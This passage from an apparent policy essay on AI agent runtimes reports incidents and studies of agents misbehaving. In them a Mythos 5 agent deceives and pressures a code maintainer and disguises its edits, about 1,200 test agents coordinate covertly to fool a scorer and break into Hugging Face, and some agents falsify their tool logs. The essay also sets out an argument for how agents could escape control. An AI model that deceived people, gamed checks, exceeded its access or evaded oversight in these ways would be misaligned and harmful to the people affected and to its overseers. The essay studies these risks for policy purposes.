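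In the worst run, the Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The change needed the approval of the maintainer, the intended victim, who refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that in several cases the agent came close to succeeding and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

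AISI had neither told the agent to deceive anyone nor specifically forbidden deception. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the exercise look impossible to complete by permitted means. That may have encouraged the agent to go out of bounds, but it also did so in runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

The model had described its targets as "personas", so perhaps it mistook real people for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI. They restarted the worst run from a summary of its history, with a simulator answering the agent's tool calls so that nothing reached the internet. They then added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise.

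With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 trials. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to three in 25 trials, but blocking the runtime's access to the maintainer's website would have prevented them all.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe the model's reasoning as "motivated" because its invalid arguments always favoured continuing the task. For example, it often treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as proof that the maintainer was artificial, although many human programmers keep such files. Such reasoning can also mislead automated checks that replace human approval. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made it sound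 legitimate.

### Many agents acting together

The largest of these incidents targeted Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

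Faults in the test made some of the tasks impossible, and agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and one set up a message board there. About 1,200 agents used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents to volunteer for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' chances of completing their own tasks.

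Most of this work was meant to deceive the program that scored the test. The agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected to find clues there about how the scorer worked. On 11 July, one of them ran its own code on the company's servers, and by that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

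The effort was also pointless, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the codes they needed and were trying to get past a further check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

No one was approving the agents' actions. The agents moved through Hugging Face's internal systems until the company cut them off on 13 July, and they gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store. METR's investigation did not cover the full breach. It relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, and a small part of the activity was missing from the data.

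METR concluded that the group of agents reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Someone approving one agent's requests might have seen only a package download or a short message to another agent, with no sign of the larger attack.

An earlier incident may have been related. According to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page, agents apparently linked to OpenAI made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki in May 2026. They reportedly used the wiki to coordinate with one another and evade restrictions. The damage was far smaller than at Hugging Face, but the wiki's owners, like Hugging Face, had no connection with the agents' work.

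### What the incident counts can show

Individual cases don't show how often agents do harm, and neither do the existing databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* holds 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 695 incidents, drawn from two public repositories as they stood on 17 June 2026, shortly before the intrusions of that July. The collection began as 3,754 records of AI incidents of every kind. Of these, 979 seemed to involve agents, but 29 were removed as duplicates and another 255 were excluded after being read.

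The registry includes demonstrations that harmed nobody, while the larger collection covers breakdowns between agents and the people who use or encounter them. Adding their totals would count some events twice.

Both depend on what people report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that one event can turn into several database entries as new articles about it appear. It still treats such databases as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much goes unreported. METR's own list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, relies mostly on public reports and carries a warning that companies may have hidden or missed much more severe incidents.

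These collections also do not count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. A company whose agent deletes its database has little reason to report it, while a laboratory whose agents attack an outsider will probably have to. The public record may therefore overrepresent dramatic accidents relative to ordinary ones.

### Agents that rewrite their own runtimes

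People were able to contain all of these incidents. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its alert, and Hugging Face shut the intruders out. A more worrying argument is that agents could improve their own runtimes until nobody can contain them. It runs as follows:

1. A runtime is a short program, and models are good at writing programs. An agent with a command line can therefore change its own runtime or write a new one.
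2. The new version may have no approval steps, limits or logs. It may also have more tools, a better memory and more helper agents.
3. If these changes make the agent better at programming, it can use its new ability to improve the runtime again.
4. An agent that obtains its own computer and its own access to a model can keep running after its user tries to stop it. As Bengio argued in 2023, avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal.

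The first step is hardly in doubt, since a working runtime can be as short as 60 lines of code. Some evidence also supports the second. Agents in the Hugging Face incident broke out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their tool calls, so the record could show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined.

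The alterations METR found were small tests meant to fool the scorer. Several agents crashed their own machines or lost the use of their tools while trying out early versions. But an agent that can falsify the record of its actions has already undermined any rule that relies on the runtime's log.

Step 3 is the weakest. None of these incidents involved an agent that became steadily more capable by rewriting its runtime. Such rewriting may not help much, because every version calls the same model, and mini-swe-agent already performs nearly as well as far more elaborate programs. An agent that could retrain the model might gain more, but retraining goes well beyond changing a runtime.

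However, an agent could escape control without step 3. It would need only to remove its limits and find somewhere to run. The hard part would be getting model calls, because a provider can close an account and a capable open-weight model needs suitable hardware. Stolen API keys are one way to get them. Anthropic reports that one attacker ran operations on a stolen key for about three weeks, and that another campaign ran entirely on stolen keys for a month. People were in charge of both, but an agent with access to the same keys could also use them.

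Work can also outlast the agent that started it. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. This is far short of an agent surviving its operator's attempt to shut it down, which did not happen in any of these cases. Escape is therefore a reasonable concern about more capable agents, while runaway improvement through the runtime alone remains speculative.

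### Would a rule on public use have prevented these cases?

The main objection to using this evidence is that several of the most serious cases happened inside AI companies or official tests. OpenAI was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and AISI was running Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking exercises built by one outside partner. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A ban on the public running AutoGPT unattended would not have prevented any of these cases.

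The conditions were also unusual, because the exercises asked the agents to attack something, and AISI and Anthropic ran the models without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its evaluations, training and other internal work, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

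Four incidents in 9.2 million runs is about one in 2.3 million. At that rate, a service that handled a million runs a day would still have an incident roughly every two days. But the rate is a poor guide to real services, because most people don't ask an agent to hack into anything and the safeguards are normally on. In AISI's test, one run in twelve went out of bounds, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the task and the surroundings.

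The reply to the objection is that widely used agents can be expected to behave the same way, because they combine similar models with similar loops. AISI (2026) makes this point in its October account of the investigation, noting that people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. To test whether the problem was limited to Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each one tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

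| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Six of the eight models made at least one attempt, so the behavior is not limited to Mythos 5 or to Anthropic. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, had the second-highest rate, but its result is hard to interpret because its reasoning stated in 89% of runs that the tool results were fabricated. It might act differently if it treated the outsiders as real.

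The low attack rates are also hard to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked far less, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, and the researchers could not tell whether this explained the drop. A measured rate of zero does not rule out rare attacks either. If Opus 5.5 had a true rate of 1%, 300 independent runs would still produce no attempts about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, which suggests that it might attack where doing so is easier.

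All of these were hacking exercises with safeguards off, so they cannot establish how agents behave in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is more useful on that question. It describes Claude exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and evading the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

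The cases Anthropic described in detail came from tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In most of them, the agent could not finish the task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer instructions might have prevented some cases, but acknowledged that people give agents vague tasks every day. It judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

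Ordinary users have fared worse. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS happened during normal programming work, and Anthropic's figures on Claude Code include seriously harmful actions that users had not asked for. MIT classifies only 2% of the reports in the AI Incident Database as coming from before a system's release, but that figure covers all kinds of AI, so it is weak evidence about agents in particular.

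The reply is therefore stronger on the type of conduct than on the scale of the damage. Agents in everyday use do get around restrictions and destroy data. But the only documented cases in which hundreds of agents attacked a company on their own initiative come from OpenAI's testing, and criminals directed the comparable thefts outside laboratories. Premise 2 holds for serious harm to individual organisations but is still a prediction for anything larger.

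A law that used the definition based on unapproved actions would cover laboratories as well as hobbyists, unless lawmakers exempted testing. They would have a good reason to exempt it, because nobody can measure what an agent does unattended without letting it run unattended. The exemption could require developers to isolate test agents so that they cannot reach strangers' computers. That requirement would have directly addressed the failures at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic, but it would apply only to developers' tests and would not affect AutoGPT on a home computer.

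## How much of the danger comes from the runtime

Premise 3 is that the runtime contributes much of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and deleted PocketOS's database combined a capable model with a runtime that let it act, so we cannot tell from those incidents how much each part contributed. Researchers can test the premise by changing the runtime while keeping the model fixed, and then doing the reverse. Most such experiments measure skill, such as the share of programming tasks an agent completes, and only a few measure conduct.

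### Simple runtimes with better models

In April 2023, AutoGPT had many features but few results. In *On AutoGPT*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that it had accomplished "absolutely nothing", then softened this a little because some people found it a quick way to do market research. But it got distracted, got stuck in loops and left work unfinished, and most of the good reports were of tasks that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do anyway. Mowshowitz expected better memory, focus and tools to improve it greatly, even if the models stayed the same.

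Runtimes did improve, but a much simpler one than AutoGPT now does far more. The clearest example is mini-swe-agent, whose only tool is a command line. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software: 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64.9% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 67.6% with Claude 4 Opus. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), gives 76.8% for a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. Changing the model therefore raised the score by 24 points while the runtime stayed much the same.

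The survey also shows how much a good runtime can improve a weak model's score. GPT-4o, a successor to the GPT-4 that AutoGPT used, scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the runtime, while the Opus models scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The lowest Opus score was almost twice the highest GPT-4o score. Different teams produced these scores without coordinating their methods, but the 34-point gap is too large for that to explain.

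Simple runtimes can also handle longer work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. Hu and colleagues tested models on it with mini-swe-agent and measured scores of 42.9% for the Chinese model Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in runs that averaged 104 and 142 steps. Nobody gave AutoGPT this test in 2023, so the comparison with it is loose. But mini-swe-agent has fewer features than AutoGPT, so extra features cannot explain its better results.

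### One model in different runtimes

The best evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and goal of each game by playing it, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs it with two different runtimes. The standard runtime is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

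| Model | Standard runtime | Adapted runtime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-6 Astra scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize. Faisal (2026) reports the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon in *ARC Prize 2026*. OpenAI ran its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, which seem to be easier, since the model scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard.

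OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the runtime made such a difference. The official runtime discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to figure out the game again on each move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score nearly tripled and it needed only a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores suggest, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra found a similarly large effect.

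The two changes preserved what the model had worked out, which the standard runtime had been discarding, but taught it nothing about the games. The model mattered at least as much as the runtime. In the standard runtime, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.43% to 70.3% in less than a year, and GPT-6 Astra scored higher there than Sol did in the adapted runtime.

A good runtime does not have to come from the model's maker. Strands Agents, which publishes an open-source runtime, says Claude Opus 5 reached 99.95% with it, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The company was advertising its own product, and it apparently used the 25 public games, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

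On programming tasks, the effect of the runtime depends on the kind of work. Hu and colleagues compared mini-swe-agent with OpenCode, a full commercial-style runtime, using ten models and three tests. On a set of difficult bug fixes, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest, and was 0.6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On ProgramBench, by contrast, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 7.3.

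Hu and colleagues suggest that bug fixing follows a fairly fixed routine, which developers may have trained the models to perform. Writing a whole program leaves much more for the agent to organise, and a strong model can use the extra tools to do it. This supports premise 3, since the open-ended work that worries Bengio is more like ProgramBench than a bug fix.

It is harder to say which features of a runtime add skill. Hu and colleagues added features to mini-swe-agent one at a time. For Qwen3.7-Max, helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, raised the ProgramBench score by 5.9 points, and a set of file tools raised it by 4.6. General-purpose helpers made the results worse. Compressing the history lowered the score by 4.9 points, although it had helped Sol on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC test compared compression with the official runtime,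 which deleted old messages, whereas mini-swe-agent kept them all.

Some studies report much larger differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a result in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a small set of bug-fixing tasks with SWE-agent and 34% with a general-purpose runtime. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a study by Starace in which changing the runtime moved a model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. In *SpatialBench* (2025), a test on biological data, better runtimes helped Claude Opus 4.5 mainly on tasks with many steps. On one group of these, clustering, its accuracy was 65.9% in one runtime and 33.3% in another.

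But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three coding runtimes on 642 tasks and found that the runtime had little effect on whether a run succeeded. The choice of runtime explained 0.3% of the variance in success, compared with 2.7% for the choice of model and 32% for the choice of task.

Those percentages make both effects look smaller than they are. If about half the runs succeed, the variance of a single result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The model explains 2.7% of that variance, which means it typically shifts the success rate by about √(0.25 × 0.027) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points. The same calculation for the runtime gives about 3 points. The model's share would have been larger if the study had included a model as weak as GPT-4.

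The results fit together if a runtime matters a great deal until it is adequate for the job and much less after that. All three runtimes in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* suited programming, so the choice mostly affected how many tokens a model used. For example, the model Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task with mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million with a runtime called Pi. The general-purpose runtime that halved Sonnet's score did not suit the work, and the official ARC runtime made the model lose earlier information.

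### Small errors over long tasks

Simple arithmetic helps explain why AutoGPT failed and why similar loops began to work once the models improved. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Practically zero |
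| 99% | 90% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% |

A model that is right 95% of the time seems quite good in a chat, where the user can spot the occasional mistake. In a 50-step loop, it fails about 92% of the time, assuming errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task. Raising its reliability to 99.9% is a modest improvement on any single answer, but it cuts the failure rate of the 50-step task to about 5%.

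Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. If an agent repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the chance that a step causes lasting damage falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If each step is 95% reliable and the agent repairs half its errors, a 50-step task succeeds 28% of the time. If it repairs 98% of them, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and the task succeeds 95% of the time. This makes the agent as dependable as one that gets 99.9% of its steps right and repairs nothing, although the repairs take extra steps.

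Recovering from an error depends on both the runtime, which has to run a test and return the error message, and the model, which has to interpret the message and find a fix. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, runs in which the agent tested its work after the last edit had roughly double the odds of success, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. Some of this difference may arise because agents run final tests mainly when the work has gone well.

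Letting the loop continue is much less useful. The typical failed run in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, so most failing agents had kept going. The large effect of the task also shows that errors are not really independent. An agent that misunderstands a task at the start will probably make a series of related mistakes, and its own checks may be based on the same misunderstanding.

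Recovery also doesn't help with irreversible actions. Suppose one action in 10,000 is a destructive mistake that can't be undone. A run of 50 actions then has a 0.5% chance of including at least one, and a run of 5,000 has a 39% chance. The model largely determines how often such mistakes occur, but the runtime determines how many actions the agent takes before anyone checks and whether a destructive command can succeed.

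### Conduct

Premise 3 also depends on whether the runtime affects behaviour, because an agent's skill matters less if it reliably behaves well. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models in five runtimes on their compliance with banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each combination. One of the Qwen models handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when the runtime included a reviewer, but 82.1% when the model had to search for the bank's policy, which is nearly three times as many errors. The newest DeepSeek model tested stayed between 87.8% and 89.7% in every runtime. With so few models, the evidence that some are more sensitive to the runtime than others is only suggestive.

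Runtimes also seem to fail in characteristic ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source runtimes on 50 tasks and found that the types of failure varied more with the runtime than with the model. Agents in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, while those in OpenHands had trouble checking their work or used up their turns. Someone supervising an agent therefore has to watch for different problems depending on the runtime.

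For serious misconduct, however, the model seems to matter more than the runtime. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through the same simulated hacking exercises, the share of runs in which the model tried to attack an outsider ranged from zero to 60%. No comparison of runtimes has found nearly as wide a range, although nobody has tested as many runtimes on such behaviour.

Models also differ in how often they ask before acting. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on a test where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment, four times the previous best. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission first and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz still considers the model "pretty misaligned" and says it often goes beyond what the user wanted.

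### Capability and authority

The runtime contributes to danger most directly by giving the agent authority to act, which none of these experiments measures. Authority is what the agent's passwords, tools and settings let it do, as distinct from capability, which is what it can do if nothing stops it.

Suppose a manager asks a model to clear out a company's old customer records, and the model writes a command that would delete every customer record. In a chat window, the command is only text, and the manager or a colleague may notice the mistake before running it. A runtime with an approval step shows the command to someone who might refuse it, though people often don't. A runtime that works unattended and holds the database password deletes the records. The model is equally skilled and makes the same mistake in all three cases.

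The runtime adds authority because it holds the permissions and can carry out an action before a person has seen it. It also makes the agent persistent, for example by running it on a timer or restarting it from saved notes. None of this requires sophisticated software.

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, argue that even a perfectly aligned agent needs limits on its authority, because that authority comes from how an organisation uses the model, not from the model's alignment. They work for a company that builds such controls, and they offer no measured results. But their argument doesn't depend on measurements, because a well-meaning agent can still misread an instruction or follow one from a stranger, and its permissions then determine how much damage it can do.

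They also point out that some limits work better outside the runtime. A check inside the agent's own program can fail along with the program, and an agent that uses an employee's password appears in the company's records as that employee. A database that blocks deletion of its backups protects them from every runtime. The user grants authority through the runtime, but the people who run other systems decide how much of that authority those systems accept.

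An agent's authority is central to accidents and prompt injections, where the agent misuses access that somebody gave it. It matters less when a criminal uses an agent to break into systems, because that depends mainly on the model's skill. It hardly matters when a model explains how to make a weapon, since the model can do that in a chat window.

The deletion at PocketOS required both a model that made the mistake and permission to delete the data, and removing either would have prevented it. Asking what percentage of the danger comes from the runtime is therefore misleading. It is more useful for lawmakers to ask whether a restriction on runtimes removes something the agent needs to do harm.

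### Restrictions that fit the evidence

The evidence is weakest for restricting how complex a runtime may be. A rule against planning tools or helper agents would reduce some models' performance on open-ended work by several points, but it would still allow simple runtimes that already complete long tasks. It would also ban extra components that make agents safer, such as the reviewer in the banking study and the automated check in Claude Code.

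Limiting memory would reduce an agent's skill much more, at least on tasks like ARC-AGI-3. But it would affect nearly every useful agent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% even when the runtime discarded its reasoning. An agent with file access can also keep its own notes.

Limits on an agent's authority have much better support. Requiring a person's approval for a short list of high-risk actions, keeping passwords away from the agent, and limiting how long it runs without review would reduce the damage a mistake can cause. These limits work whatever the model's skill, and they become more valuable as agents take on longer tasks with wider access. But they don't make the model less capable, so they offer little protection against someone who removes them on purpose.

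Because some runtimes have large effects, the choice of runtime also matters when testing a model. A tester who used only the standard runtime would have measured Gemini 4 Argon at 49.8% on ARC-AGI-3, about half its score in another runtime. Safety tests should use the best runtime that a determined user could plausibly obtain, or testers may mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

Developers now train models to act as agents, so the model supplies much of what AutoGPT's prompt tried to add. OpenAI says it trains its current models to reason privately between tool calls and to continue from a summary when a conversation gets too long, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. Sol's low score in the official runtime showed that this training also makes a model somewhat dependent on a suitable runtime. But OpenAI offers the features that runtime lacked to any programmer as API settings, so someone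 writing a new runtime does not have to invent them.

Models can also build features that a runtime lacks. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox where it could run code, the model wrote its own planners, search programs and persistent notes for each game. For a maze with moving guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. If the law banned such features in runtimes, a model with a command line could rewrite many of them during the task.

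Premise 3 therefore holds for authority but is weak for capability, and it weakens further as more of an agent's skill comes from training. A complete ban on runtimes would remove both authority and capability, because a model cannot act without a runtime. But training cannot give a model authority, such as a customer's bank password and permission to use it unsupervised. The runtime supplies that authority, and lawmakers can restrict it without banning the program.

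## Whether a restriction could be enforced

Limits on what an agent may do reduce damage only while they are on, and many users prefer to turn them off. Premise 4 is that some authority could find out who is running a forbidden program, or stop it from working. An agent depends on several parties besides its user, and each of them could stop some agents.

| Point of control | What it can see | What it can block | Main gap |
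|---|---|---|---|
| Site that distributes the code | Published programs and who uploaded them | Downloads from that site | Existing copies and newly written runtimes |
| User's computer | Everything the program does, if someone inspects it | Any program the computer's owner forbids | Nobody routinely inspects private computers |
| Model provider | Prompts, tool calls, timing and the paying account | All further model calls | Agents that use open-weight models |
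| Cloud host | The customer, the rented hardware and the amount of network traffic | The whole rented machine | The host doesn't normally look inside the machine |
| Website or payment service | Visits, logins and orders | Access or the transaction | Agents that look like ordinary customers, and actions elsewhere |

The only reliable way to establish whether a person approved an action is to inspect the computer that runs the agent. Anyone who can't do that has to guess or trust what the runtime reports. This makes a rule on unattended running hard to enforce, because the rule depends on whether a person approved the agent's actions.

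### Code sites and private computers

GitHub could take down AutoGPT in minutes, but people would keep their copies and could post them elsewhere. They could also write a replacement, since a working runtime can be 60 lines long and a model will produce one on request. A site that scanned for programs with the basic loop would also catch coding agents that ask the user before running each command.

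A takedown would mostly affect people who can't program, and they would probably move to hosted agents such as Muse, which are much easier to regulate.

Enforcement on users' computers works best for employers, who own the machines and can search them. Even they may not know what is running. Oswal and Cadeddu note that anyone who can call an API can create an agent, so a company has to search for its agents and can't rely on a list. A control system that covers only the agents it knows about "governs the compliant subset", they write. They suggest checking several records against each other for mismatches, such as the company's code, its running programs and the passwords it has issued. For example, a running program that holds a password but appears nowhere in the company's code deserves attention. They have written software to do this scanning but have not yet built it into their working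 product.

A government has no such records for private homes. Police could examine a computer after an agent had done harm, which might help to convict the user but would not prevent the harm.

### Model providers and outside runtimes

A model provider is much better placed to enforce a restriction. It receives much of the agent's history with each request, and it can stop a run partway through by refusing the next one. The number of requests can also suggest that an agent is running. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), a person might send dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

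The runtime handles approval after the model has replied, so the provider receives the same command output whether or not a user approved the command. A very quick response suggests that nobody read the request, but it may also mean that the user had sensibly allowed harmless commands in advance.

Several providers restricted outside runtimes in 2026, mainly to control costs. Anthropic sells access to Claude through flat monthly subscriptions and an API that charges by the token. Heavy users save a lot with a subscription. One user quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses* estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 of tokens at API prices, while the most expensive subscription cost $200. Some outside runtimes, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode, had been running on these subscriptions without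 Anthropic's permission.

In January, Anthropic blocked third-party tools from using its subscribers' logins. Its abuse filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and it had to reverse the bans. In February, Google restricted Gemini subscribers who used OpenClaw, without warning, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a timeline on a personal website. Anthropic changed its terms the same month so that subscribers could use their logins only in its own products.

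The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* reports that from 5 April, people who wanted to run OpenClaw with Claude had to buy extra usage or pay for the API. An analyst writes in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* that his assistant then cost $25 to $50 a day, which he found unacceptable. In May, Anthropic partly relented and gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside runtimes.

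Users had several ways around these restrictions, most of them legitimate. They could pay API prices, which Anthropic had allowed throughout, or change provider. VentureBeat reports that OpenCode's makers immediately launched their own $200-a-month plan and announced that they were working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans in OpenCode. OpenAI later supported two more outside runtimes, according to the timeline.

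Providers can therefore recognise many outside runtimes and block them quickly, though they make some mistakes. If only one company does this, it loses customers to its rivals. A law that bound every provider would prevent that, at least among the companies it covered. But the providers were enforcing a rule about which program a subscriber used. A rule about unattended running is harder to enforce, because permitted programs, including Claude Code, can also run unattended.

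Criminals also use stolen API keys, in which case checking the identity of the paying customer would only point to the victim.

### Websites and payment services

In September, Amazon asked Meta to stop its Muse AI assistant from using Amazon's store. Meta refused, and customers who tried to shop with Muse began to receive an automatic refusal, according to Kitson's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent* (2026). Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026) reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. By mid-October, users were reporting that Dots could not shop on Amazon either. Meta made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Best Buy and other retailers instead of fighting the block,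 according to a report in The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026).

Amazon had more trouble with Perplexity's Comet assistant, which did not identify itself in its user-agent string, the short label that tells a website which software is visiting. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Amazon identified and blocked the assistant at first, and the two companies dispute whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the label. Amazon's employees spent many hours developing tools to detect and block the assistant. The court has since refused to change its ruling, which favored Perplexity (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Amazon has to rely largely on those tools and its own terms.

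Muse was probably easier to spot because its visits come from Meta's computers. Comet's visits come from the customer's own connection, as do AutoGPT's when someone runs it at home. The agents that are hardest to regulate by other means are therefore also hard for websites to spot.

Many other companies now block agents. 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of 200 websites in which about half of the large retailers and popular brands did not let AI assistants complete a purchase. CNBC found that Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out, according to an article quoted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets, and Yelp admits only those with paid access to its data.

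Banks have gone further than most shops, because an agent with a customer's password can move money. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes restrictions at several banks. JPMorgan Chase has blocked some services that customers use to share their login details with agents. Axios reported that agents had apparently gone beyond customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026).

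American Express has warned customers that agents using their passwords may no longer be able to connect, and it plans to protect customers against mistaken charges by eligible registered agents. Together, these measures give honest users a reason to choose an agent that the company can identify.

These blocks were the companies' own decisions, and some serve commercial interests. Amazon has its own agents and has said it expects to work with outside ones eventually, for the right "value exchange". The blocks also apply equally to agents that ask before each purchase and agents that don't. They cover only what happens on the company's site, so a retailer can't prevent an agent from deleting its user's files.

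### When permitted agents can't get in

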